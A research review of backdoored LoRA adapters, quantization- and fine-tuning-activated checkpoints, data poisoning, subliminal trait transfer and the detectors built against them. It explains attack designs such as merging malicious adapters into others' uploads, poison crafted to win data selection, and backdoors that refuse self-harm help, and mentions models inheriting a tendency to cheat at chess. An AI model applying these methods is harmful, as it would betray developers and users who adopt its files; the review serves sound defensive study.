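Researchers have built adapters that improve a model at a useful task and also carry a learned backdoor, a combination missing from the known incidents. Critics of this work question why anyone would download one. They argue that developers have little reason to install a copy of a model from an unknown account, since Meta, Alibaba and other large companies give away models that thousands of people have tested, and that a backdoored model harms nobody if nobody downloads it.

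### Why anyone would download a stranger's model

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) accepts the objection for full models, since developers can get Llama directly from Meta, but argues that adapters are different. Adapters are easy to try, and individuals share them, so a developer who wants one for a particular task often has no well-known publisher to turn to. If a stranger's adapter improves the model at that task, the developer has a reason to use it that they would not have for a stranger's copy of Llama.

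To show how common shared adapters are, the team counted those listed on Hugging Face for four popular base models on 8 May 2025. Llama 2 7B had 1,909, and the other three, from Meta and Mistral, had between 848 and 936 each. At least 92% of the adapters for each model were LoRAs. A search of the whole site for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results.

These upload counts show a large supply but not how many people use it, and strong fine-tunes often go almost unnoticed. The argument is most convincing for tasks that no large company serves. One of the team's examples is roleplay, in which a model speaks as a particular fictional character. There are a great many characters, and fans trade adapters for them in semi-private groups. A company that wants ordinary coding help has better-known options, including the official model with a good prompt.

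### One backdoor in many adapters

An attacker who relies on niche tasks needs many adapters, because each one appeals to few people. Liu and colleagues therefore looked for an efficient way to produce them. In their design, the attacker trains the malicious behaviour once, in a separate adapter, and merges it with helpful adapters that other people have already uploaded. The merge needs no training for each new task, and the helpful adapters supply the performance gain, so the attacker does not have to produce it.

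The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The helpful adapters covered eight commonsense reasoning tests, medical exam questions (MedQA) and short Python programming problems (MBPP). The team combined them with three kinds of malicious behaviour: answering harmful requests, abusing the user and refusing harmless requests. The table gives average results, in percent, for Llama with the recommended version of the attack.

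| Task | Model without adapter | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapter | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 70.4 | 87.5 | 84.7 | 95.8 |
| Medical questions | not given | 65.0 | 62.5 | 98.1 |
| Programming | not given | 43.7 | 34.0 | 99.6 |

On commonsense reasoning, the backdoored adapters kept 84% of the clean adapters' gain. This figure comes from the average score across 15 combinations of adapter type and malicious behaviour, one of which scored 55.8%, well below the model without any adapter. The other 14 scored between 84.7% and 87.4%, and their average of 86.8% is less than a point below the clean adapters. An attacker would test the adapters before uploading them and discard the one that failed, so the 84% figure understates the gain an attacker could offer.

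In programming, however, the backdoored adapters lost almost ten points, more than a fifth of the clean score. A developer who compared one with the original helpful adapter would choose the original. The results also don't show whether the backdoored adapters improve programming at all, because there is no score for the model without an adapter.

Results also varied between models. On Mistral, with a different arrangement of triggers, the attack lowered the commonsense reasoning score by only half a point, but the backdoor worked on just 73% of triggered prompts. The team ran each experiment once, so some of the variation may be chance. The commonsense results still show that one file can provide a large, real gain and carry a working backdoor.

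### A coding score that hides a backdoor

An earlier version of the study, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (2024), shows most simply why a score cannot identify a backdoored file. Liu, Liu and colleagues started with a coding adapter for Llama 2 7B, trained on about 20,000 programming examples, and made two backdoored versions. One gave negative answers to questions about Joe Biden, and the other worked the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI.

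MBPP's standard test set has 500 problems, which gives the following numbers of correct solutions.

| Model | MBPP score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.174 | 87 |
| With the clean adapter | 0.198 | 99 |
| With the Biden backdoor | 0.220 | 110 |
| With the Amazon backdoor | 0.194 | 97 |

Both backdoors worked. The average positivity of answers about Biden fell from 73 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. "Amazon" appeared in 85% of answers to questions about OpenAI, compared with none of the clean adapter's answers.

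Suppose a developer finds all three adapters on a hub and tests them on MBPP. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring adapters both have backdoors, and the clean one scores between them, so no cutoff separates clean from malicious. A developer who picks the highest scorer gets a backdoor, and one who rejects it as too good to be true could still pick the other backdoored adapter. MBPP's programming problems don't involve Biden or OpenAI, so the score is almost no guide to how an adapter answers questions about them.

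The Biden adapter's score of 0.220 does not show that a backdoor improves coding. The adapter solved 11 more problems than the clean one, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for that difference, though the true figure is probably somewhat smaller because both adapters attempted the same problems. The clean adapter's lead over plain Llama is also only about one standard error.

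The backdoored versions had also received extra training, which can move a coding score up or down whatever the examples contain. A fair comparison would give the clean adapter the same amount of extra training on harmless examples and repeat the experiment from several random starting points. In mathematics, the two backdoored adapters scored 0.293 and 0.299, above plain Llama (0.277) but slightly below the clean adapter (0.302). These results suggest that the coding improvement would not hold up.

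In a later experiment, Lelle (2026, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*) trained adapters that make a small Qwen model detect prompt injections, meaning text that tries to hijack an AI system. An adapter trained on clean data classified 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly, and so did one whose training data included 25 poisoned examples. When the trigger was present, the second adapter let through all 60 of the malicious test prompts. A company choosing between the two by accuracy could therefore have installed a filter that an attacker could bypass.

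### Attacks designed to preserve the gain

Training an adapter to be both useful and malicious can make it worse at each, because the two aims can require conflicting changes to the weights. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for focusing on malicious behaviour and neglecting the usefulness that leads people to adopt adapters. Their method balances the two aims during training and reduces the conflict between them. It raised attack success by 16.0% and average performance on several useful tasks by 16.5%. These gains are apparently relative to earlier attacks, so they show that attackers can give up less performance than before, but not that a backdoored adapter outperforms a clean one.

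In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen and colleagues added backdoors to adapters that other people had published. They did not need the original training data, because they had a language model write suitable inputs and recorded the public adapter's answers. They then trained a malicious adapter on a poisoned version of this material and merged it with the original adapter, changing the parts that mattered most to the original task as little as possible.

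The team reports detailed results for four adapters. Each adapter's task scores use a different scale, so scores can be compared only within a row. The fourth column comes from a separate check in which the team trained clean adapters on the generated data.

| Adapter's task | Original | Backdoored | Clean, trained on generated data | Attack success | Triggered by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
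| Judging whether text is safe | 0.931 | 0.954 | 0.958 | 82% | 7% |
| General chat | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.761 | 78% | 35% |
| Masking personal data | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 77% | 18% |
| Medical advice | 0.649 | 0.643 | 0.667 | 67% | 34% |

Two of the backdoored adapters scored higher than the originals. Someone who tested both the original safety judge and the backdoored version would have a reason to prefer the backdoored one, which labels malicious content as safe whenever a particular sentence appears.

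Chen and colleagues suggest that the generated examples helped the adapters generalise, and that the merge strengthened weights useful for the task. The fourth column supports the first explanation, since clean adapters trained on the generated data did at least as well as the backdoored ones in both cases. An honest developer could therefore have obtained the improvement in much the same way, without the backdoor.

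As the last column shows, between 7% and 35% of inputs without the trigger still produced the malicious behaviour. This rate was much lower than for most of the other attacks the team tried, but a developer who read a few dozen answers on the right subject might still notice something odd. For example, the medical adapter was supposed to recommend a certain brand of medicine when the input mentioned a basketball player, but it sometimes did so when no player was mentioned. A benchmark that reports only a total score would not reveal these lapses.

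The team also added a backdoor to a public adapter that turns plain text into database queries, without reducing the adapter's performance.

### Checkpoints that become harmful later

In the adapter experiments, the file that the developer tests already contains the malicious behaviour. Some full checkpoints, however, behave well at first and become harmful only after the developer changes them.

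Some attacks rely on quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, so many different weights end up the same. If the allowed values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can adjust a malicious model's weights without changing what they round to, so that the model looks harmless at full precision but is still malicious when quantized.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), an early study of the problem, reports that 82.6% of the code one model wrote was secure at full precision, but less than 3% was secure after a common form of 8-bit compression. Users create the harmful version when they compress the model on their own machines, so a hub that tested the uploaded file would find nothing wrong with it.

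That attack worked only on simple rounding methods. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended it to GGUF, a family of more complicated formats commonly used to run models on home computers. They tested three models and nine GGUF formats. Compression changed the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, the insertion of chosen content by 85.0 points and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points.

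Many people download already compressed copies of models from accounts such as lmstudio-community. A repackager could therefore unknowingly turn a malicious checkpoint into its harmful form by compressing it, then distribute it under a trusted name.

Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes checkpoints that perform well and behave normally until a user trains them further, even on harmless data. The attacker simulates the fine-tuning that users are likely to do and trains the model to misbehave afterwards. The bad behaviour emerged across different datasets, training lengths and training methods. Developers who adopt such a checkpoint to fine-tune it may therefore activate the attack themselves.

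A developer can catch some of these attacks by testing the model again in its final form. The compressed code model, for example, writes insecure code in response to ordinary requests, without a secret trigger. But the second test has to check for security, because a coding benchmark usually checks whether a program gives the correct output, and insecure code can pass.

The original objection applies more directly to these checkpoints than to adapters, because the checkpoints compete with official models. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* suggests that an attacker could attract users with high benchmark scores, but preserving a model's ability is easier than improving it. However, the popularity of Jackrong's Qwen fine-tunes shows that the objection is not decisive, even for full checkpoints from an individual's account.

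### Adoption is assumed, not measured

None of these attack studies measures whether people would adopt the malicious files. Liu and colleagues say in *LoRATK* that attackers can't control whether users download an adapter, so they count an attack as successful if the adapter keeps its performance and its backdoor. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes that people with limited computing power will download a malicious checkpoint and compress it.

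The same assumption appears in research on image generators, where LoRAs often add a visual style or a character. *Customization under Fire* (2026) states that users typically choose these LoRAs by their preview images, titles and community ratings. That is plausible, and the most popular image LoRAs have at least hundreds of thousands of downloads. But if users do choose this way, an attractive picture may matter more than any measured gain, so this is weak evidence that better performance attracts users to backdoored adapters.

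Researchers could test the assumption safely by uploading harmless adapters from new accounts, some with a real improvement and some without, stating the scores accurately, and comparing the downloads. They could also run a short survey asking the people who downloaded the adapters what they had checked first. If the better adapters attracted no more users than the others, the answer in *LoRATK* would look much weaker, even if the attack works well in the laboratory.

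### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Inspecting an adapter directly might reveal a backdoor even if scores can't. A reliable detector would make an adapter's origin less important, because a developer could check the file rather than trust an unknown author.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, built a detector that reads only the weights and never runs the model. An adapter's change to a weight matrix, BA, can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The team reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, "if this trigger, then that response", and should therefore concentrate the change in one direction. One of its measures is:

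concentration = largest singular value / sum of all singular values

The concentration is 0.8 if the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, and 0.4 if they are 4, 3 and 3. The detector combines this measure with four others, including the overall size of the change and how much it depends on a few extreme numbers, and compares the results with those of adapters known to be clean.

The team made 500 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, 400 clean and 100 backdoored, to develop the detector. On a test set of 50 backdoored and 50 clean adapters, it caught 48 of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged one clean one, an accuracy of 97%. The paper gives the false-positive rate as under 2%, but one in 50 is exactly 2%. With only 50 clean adapters in the test, the true rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 11%.

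The team made all the backdoored adapters in the test itself, using ordinary training. An attacker who knows about the detector could try to spread the malicious change over more directions, and the team leaves open how well the detector would then work. Anyone can run a published detector, so an attacker could also make several backdoored adapters and upload only one that passes.

### What a 2% false-positive rate means on a hub

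In the test set, half the adapters were malicious. On a real hub the share is unknown, but surely far smaller, and this changes what a warning means. If p is the share of malicious adapters, and the detector catches 96% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, then:

probability that a flagged adapter is malicious = 0.96p / (0.96p + 0.02(1 − p))

The table applies this to a hub with 100,000 adapters.

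| Share malicious | Malicious adapters | Caught | Clean adapters flagged | Chance that a flagged adapter is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 960 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 96 | 1,998 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

If one adapter in 1,000 is malicious, a hub that deleted every adapter the detector flagged would remove about 21 harmless ones for each malicious one. Investigating all 2,094 warnings by hand would be slow, and an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may never be sure whether an adapter is malicious.

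For a single developer, the detector is more useful than it appears from these figures. Someone with several good adapters to choose from loses little by dropping a flagged one, even if the warning is probably false. If one adapter in 1,000 is malicious, a pass also lowers the chance that a given adapter is malicious to about 1 in 24,500. This estimate holds only if attackers don't try to evade the detector and the developer's adapter resembles those in the test.

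A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. Two independent detectors with these error rates would both flag 92 of the 100 malicious adapters but only about 40 of the 99,900 clean ones. An adapter flagged by both would then be malicious about 70% of the time. In practice, the same unusual but harmless adapters might trigger both detectors, making the second less useful.

### Detectors on other models

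A developer is unlikely to use exactly the base model on which researchers tuned a detector. In the security-filter experiments, Lelle examined how much this matters using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A weight-based backdoor detector reached an AUC of 1 on adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 but only 0.65 on adapters for the 7-billion-parameter version. At the larger size, random initialization affected the weights more than the poisoned examples did. A warning threshold set for LoRA adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

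Lelle describes the weight-based method as tied to the base model on which it was calibrated. For adapters of different ranks, setting a new threshold was enough to separate the two groups perfectly. That would not have been enough for the larger Qwen model, where the AUC was 0.65, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. No other single measure of the same kind got above 0.70 on that model. On a small Llama model, the original measure failed, but several others separated the adapters perfectly.

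The groups of adapters were small, with only four clean ones for the larger Qwen model and six adapters in total for Llama. A later version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did better by keeping separate measurements for different parts of the adapter. It separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but it too needs labelled clean and backdoored adapters for each new model family. A developer who wants to check one adapter for a recently released model is unlikely to have these.

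Lelle's alternative was to run the adapter, put many different phrases in front of test prompts, and look for phrases that change the answers. The warning thresholds from the small Qwen model worked without adjustment on the larger Qwen model and on Llama.

The tester doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to similar phrases. An adapter trained to react to a citation of one internet standard also reacted to citations of other standards in the same series, but it mostly ignored those from other organisations, even when they had the same form. The test phrases therefore had to be fairly similar to the trigger. When they were, the behavioural test separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. Otherwise, it caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters with no false alarms.

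Other triggers were harder to find. When the trigger was longer and made of common words, one of the test's two measures failed completely if the phrases did not resemble it. Lelle's filter also gives only two answers, which makes a change easy to see. A general assistant can respond to a prompt in many acceptable ways, so a tester would have to decide which differences were suspicious.

### The TrojAI programme

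The largest effort to find backdoors by inspection was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Several teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models with and without planted backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes, much as Lelle did, that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when clean examples are available for comparison, but performs significantly worse on large ones.

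Trigger inversion, which searches backwards for an input that makes the model misbehave, was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needs far more computing power. Methods that worked for images often failed for language, and the report calls traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. This judgement is much bleaker than Lelle's results suggest, but the two are compatible because Lelle looked for fixed phrases in small models with a narrow task, while Reese and colleagues are also concerned about triggers that consist of an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

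The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural" trojans. A model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it like a trigger. Natural trojans complicate the idea of a false positive, since a detector might correctly flag a dangerous flaw in an honest uploader's model. They also mean that a detector cannot establish intent. To find out whether someone planted the behaviour, an investigator would need to know who made the model and how.

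Inspection therefore reduces the need for provenance but does not eliminate it. Detectors miss some backdoors even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them, and a theorem in cryptography implies that certain backdoors can escape every efficient test. Provenance isn't sufficient either, because a trusted publisher can unknowingly release a model with a natural trojan or train on poisoned data. Reese and colleagues recommend using both inspection and provenance, along with careful selection of training data, filters on a running model's inputs and outputs, and continued monitoring.

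A developer who finds a backdoor may be unable to remove it. The TrojAI teams reduced the effect of backdoors but could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues tried merging backdoored adapters with another adapter trained for safety. The backdoor success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapters and only to 98.5% for the programming ones. A developer can delete a separate adapter file and return to the base model, but if the uploader has already merged the adapter into a full checkpoint, the developer has to give up the whole checkpoint and anything built on it.

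## Experiments with datasets that improve a model and pass on hidden behaviour

A developer who doesn't trust a stranger's adapter can train their own. The company in the database example could download a public set of 100,000 questions paired with correct queries and fine-tune the official model on it. The company would do the training itself and could read, search or delete any example, which seems safer than using a file of weights that are just numbers. But the model learns from the combined effect of all the examples, which is hard to judge by reading them one at a time. Harmful examples may be too rare to come across, or each may look harmless on its own.

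### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more. The team trained 72 models from scratch, including repeats, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Larger models got more clean text, as is usual.

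Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

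Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. The poisoned model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without the poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. In its summary, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

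A near-constant number is bad news for anyone who adds a large outside dataset. Mixing it with plenty of clean data gives little protection, and checking a random sample works less well as the dataset grows. If a dataset of N examples includes k poisoned ones, and someone reads n examples at random, then:

probability of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

The table assumes 250 poisoned examples.

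| Size of dataset | Chance of seeing one among 200 examples | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | about 120 |
| 100,000 | 39% | about 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | about 12,000 |

If attackers had to poison 1% of any dataset, reading 300 examples would give a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, whatever the dataset's size. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a poisoned example. Gibberish is easy to recognise, but a plausible query that leaks one extra column from a database is not.

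### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case in which someone could read every training example and still miss what a model would learn from them. They gave a teacher model an instruction such as "You love cats" and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They deleted any answer that contained something other than numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction, but when asked for its favourite animal, it tended to choose the teacher's.

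*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 number sequences per dataset. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, this rose to 20.8% with a rank-8 LoRA and 50.4% with a rank-32 LoRA, but only 22.0% with a rank-256 LoRA. The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers at test time.

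Subliminal learning can occur without LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it after full retraining of a small model. Nief and colleagues, however, found no effect when they retrained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. The effect also varies a lot between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms it for Qwen and, more weakly, for Gemma, but reports almost none for Ministral.

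*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation. Telling a model that it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers the model picks. A student with the same internal structure learns to imitate those picks by acquiring a similar vector, so it also comes to favour cats. Undoing this change inside a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

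This explains why the filter failed. It removed references to cats, but the signal was in the choice of numbers. Some of that signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only the teacher's frequencies, they kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models.

### Skills, backdoors and cheating

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unrelated data could pass on traits more complicated than a fondness for wolves, which is harmless and which a short instruction can also produce.

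Researchers first trained a Qwen teacher model to count letters, then collected its answers to 11,000 everyday instructions and removed anything about spelling or counting letters. Student models trained on these answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% in a setup that adapted only some of the model's layers. A control student, trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. A dataset can therefore improve a model's performance on a task even when nothing in the dataset appears to be about that task.

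Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. Their training data included the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next number, which a downloaded text dataset normally doesn't include. With the numbers alone, the team needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French on 8.5% of prompts with women's names.

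In a third experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at a chess task that a model could win only by hacking the game. Its students, also trained on number sequences and probabilities, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Transfer between different base models

If a student model can pick up a trait only when it shares the teacher's internal structure, a developer could avoid the problem by using data from an unrelated model. In one of several results that support this, Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron on the Qwen teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5% on letter counting, against 9.3% for its control. Training Nemotron directly on the task raised its score to 80.9%, so the model was capable of learning it.

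Tang and colleagues looked for weaker transfer by running thousands of small experiments with animal preferences. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. The last column gives the typical increase in those successful runs only.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
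|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Hidden behaviour can therefore pass between models that don't share a base model, though number sequences usually had only a tiny effect in those cases. The largest increases between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability, and an adopter would probably notice that damage.

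Ordinary language can carry a trait between model families much more easily. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the teacher model answered everyday requests briefly, with a hidden instruction to favour a person, country or religion. The team deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. For example, the teacher explained what an API is with "A software intermediary."

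Students from other families still acquired the preference. GPT-4.1, trained on answers that Google's Gemma 3 wrote under a hidden instruction to favour Ronald Reagan, named him in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. Students trained on answers written without the instruction almost never did. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects, so a student can pick up hints that a filter misses, but they have not identified those hints.

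The effect depended on the share of biased examples, unlike that of the backdoors in the study by Souly and colleagues. A set with 2,000 biased examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Adding clean data may therefore weaken a subtle preference even though it does little against an explicit trigger.

Selecting examples from existing human-preference data can have similar effects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that chosen subsets of a public preference dataset made several models more sycophantic or misaligned. An uploader could publish such a subset and truthfully say that every example came from a respected source.

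These results matter for the Qwen models trained on reasoning attributed to Claude, because ordinary text may transfer unwanted traits even between different model families.

### Datasets that raise a score and plant a backdoor

Dubiński and colleagues passed on a skill and a backdoor in separate experiments, so their results only suggest that one dataset could do both. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where they fine-tuned small Qwen and Gemma models on partly poisoned data. All 30 combinations of model, task and method produced a benchmark gain and a backdoor that worked at least 82% of the time.

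In the version closest to the database example, the attacker supplies only training data and the developer tests the model on a clean benchmark.

| Task | Poisoned examples | Benchmark gain, Qwen / Gemma, in points | Backdoor success, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 5% | 2.3 / 3.6 | 96% / 100% |
| Labelling the mood of tweets | 10% | 17.4 / 20.6 | 100% / 100% |
| Answering harmless requests that sound risky | 2% | 37.3 / 36.4 | 92% / 100% |

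In the last task, training made the models much less likely to refuse harmless requests overall, but the backdoor made them refuse requests about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. A company that bought the dataset to make its assistant more helpful would get a better benchmark score, which could hide the fact that the assistant was turning away some of the users who most needed help.

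The poisoned examples probably did not cause the gains. In the first two tasks, Wu and colleagues compared each trained model with the same model before training, so the correct examples, which made up 90–95% of the data, could account for the improvement. A clean copy of the dataset might well have done slightly better, but a developer who has only the poisoned copy can't compare the two. Wu and colleagues ran each combination once and did not test whether developers would adopt the data.

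Some of the other combinations produced both a false score and a backdoor. The attacker poisoned the benchmark's test questions, and the developer improperly trained on them. This raised the Qwen model's MMLU score from 58.7% to 99.0%. When the developer had another model rewrite the questions and then deleted any that were too close to the originals, the score was still 93.4% and the backdoor worked 99.4% of the time. This resembles the careless reuse of test questions seen on the Open LLM Leaderboard, except that here an attacker had poisoned the questions.

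The training method also affected how often the backdoor worked. When the team used preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another, the benchmark gains remained but the backdoor never worked more than 30% of the time.

### Reading and filtering the data

Reading samples works best when poisoned examples are frequent and obvious. At the 2% rate in the table above, a random sample of 150 examples has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. A careful reader might notice its wrong answer, but ordinary datasets contain mistakes too. Reading is much less useful against subliminal data, where no single example is wrong. Draganov and colleagues thought their examples looked benign, but they did not formally test human reviewers.

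Draganov and colleagues tested automatic filters on a known dataset in which a nonsense word served as the trigger, and the filters caught every poisoned example. On the team's own datasets, no filter caught more than 6%. One filter was a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time when trained on the Reagan data this filter had cleaned. When another model reworded every answer, the rate fell only to 60%.

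A filter can also fail because it targets the wrong kind of unusual example. Wu and colleagues tried removing examples whose wording was unusually hard to predict, or whose answers were hard for the model to learn. These filters caught almost none of the poisoned examples, which were easier than the clean ones on both measures. In two of the three tasks, every poisoned example's answer was easier to learn than any clean example's. Removing the easiest examples would have caught the poison, but a developer would have had to know to do this, and in an ordinary dataset it might have discarded many good examples.

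In the same study, paraphrasing the examples with a language model removed every trigger made of rare nonsense words and almost every trigger made of invisible characters. Triggers based on a topic or on the format of the answer options survived in over 99% of cases, because a good paraphrase keeps both.

Deduplication removes repeated examples, so it should catch an attack that pastes in the same poisoned example hundreds of times. It can also reveal that a "new" dataset is mostly a copy of an old one. It probably would not have helped much in these experiments. Each document used by Souly and colleagues had different ordinary text and different gibberish, so a search for exact copies would have kept them all. Comparing the data with benchmark questions is a separate check, for contamination.

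### Selection that favours the poison

Developers often have more data than they want to train on, so they use a program, called a selector, to score each example's usefulness and keep the best. This can make poisoning worse. In *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026), an attacker wrote several versions of each harmful example and submitted the one that a selector would rate highest. The team measured the result as:

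concentration = share of poison in the selected data / share of poison in all the data

With one common selector, poisoned examples were 6.07 times as concentrated in the selected data as in the original data. The trained model refused 94% of harmless test requests, up from none, while its general capability score fell only from 73.2 to 73.0. When only 1% of the original data was poisoned, the concentration exceeded 10, so more than a tenth of the selected examples were poisoned.

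No selector was safe against every hidden behaviour. One that resisted the refusal examples strongly favoured insecure code, and another did the opposite. Ren and colleagues therefore kept only examples that two dissimilar selectors both ranked highly. They also checked whether any supplier's examples got through more often than expected by chance. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this cut the concentration of insecure code from 6.67 to zero and of false facts from 3.59 to 0.67, with no loss of capability.

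The supplier check needs a reliable record of who contributed each example. An honest supplier with unusually good data would also stand out, so a warning is only a reason to investigate further. An attacker could try to avoid a warning by splitting the examples among several accounts.

### Training a trial model

A developer can also train a disposable model on the dataset and see how it behaves, which tests the combined effect of the examples in a way that reading them can't. When Draganov and colleagues asked their biased models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, an AI judge found something odd in 100% of evaluations, compared with 30% for the clean model. Direct questions were much less effective on versions that showed the bias only after a trigger.

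Testing a small sample of a dataset can miss a backdoor that training on the full dataset would create. If 250 of a dataset's 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random tenth of it will contain about 25 of them, well below the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the pretraining experiments. Training a smaller model on the whole dataset is a better way to save money, because Souly and colleagues found similar results at every model size they tried. For subliminal traits, though, the trial should use the same base model as the final one, since a smaller model may not learn the same traits from the data.

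A test for a single exact preference could miss a trait the student has acquired. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original one. The system prompt in the trial should match the one used in training, given how much it mattered in the wolf case. The developer also needs a control model trained on comparable clean data, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even neutral fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences. Some traits in that study rose and fell during training, so testing only at the end would have missed them.

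The same study limited the damage by penalising the student early in training for moving away from the base model, then gradually relaxing the penalty. When the training data was maths solutions in French, the student kept much of its gain on GSM8K and still answered English questions in English.

Newer methods aim to find a trait when the tester doesn't know what to ask about. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Qwen model separately on different kinds of data from one teacher, including maths, commonsense reasoning and news summaries. The teacher's hidden preference changed the weights in much the same way every time, while other changes varied with the kind of data. When the team identified the most consistent part of the change and amplified it, the model began mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers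 to unrelated questions. Removing that part suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

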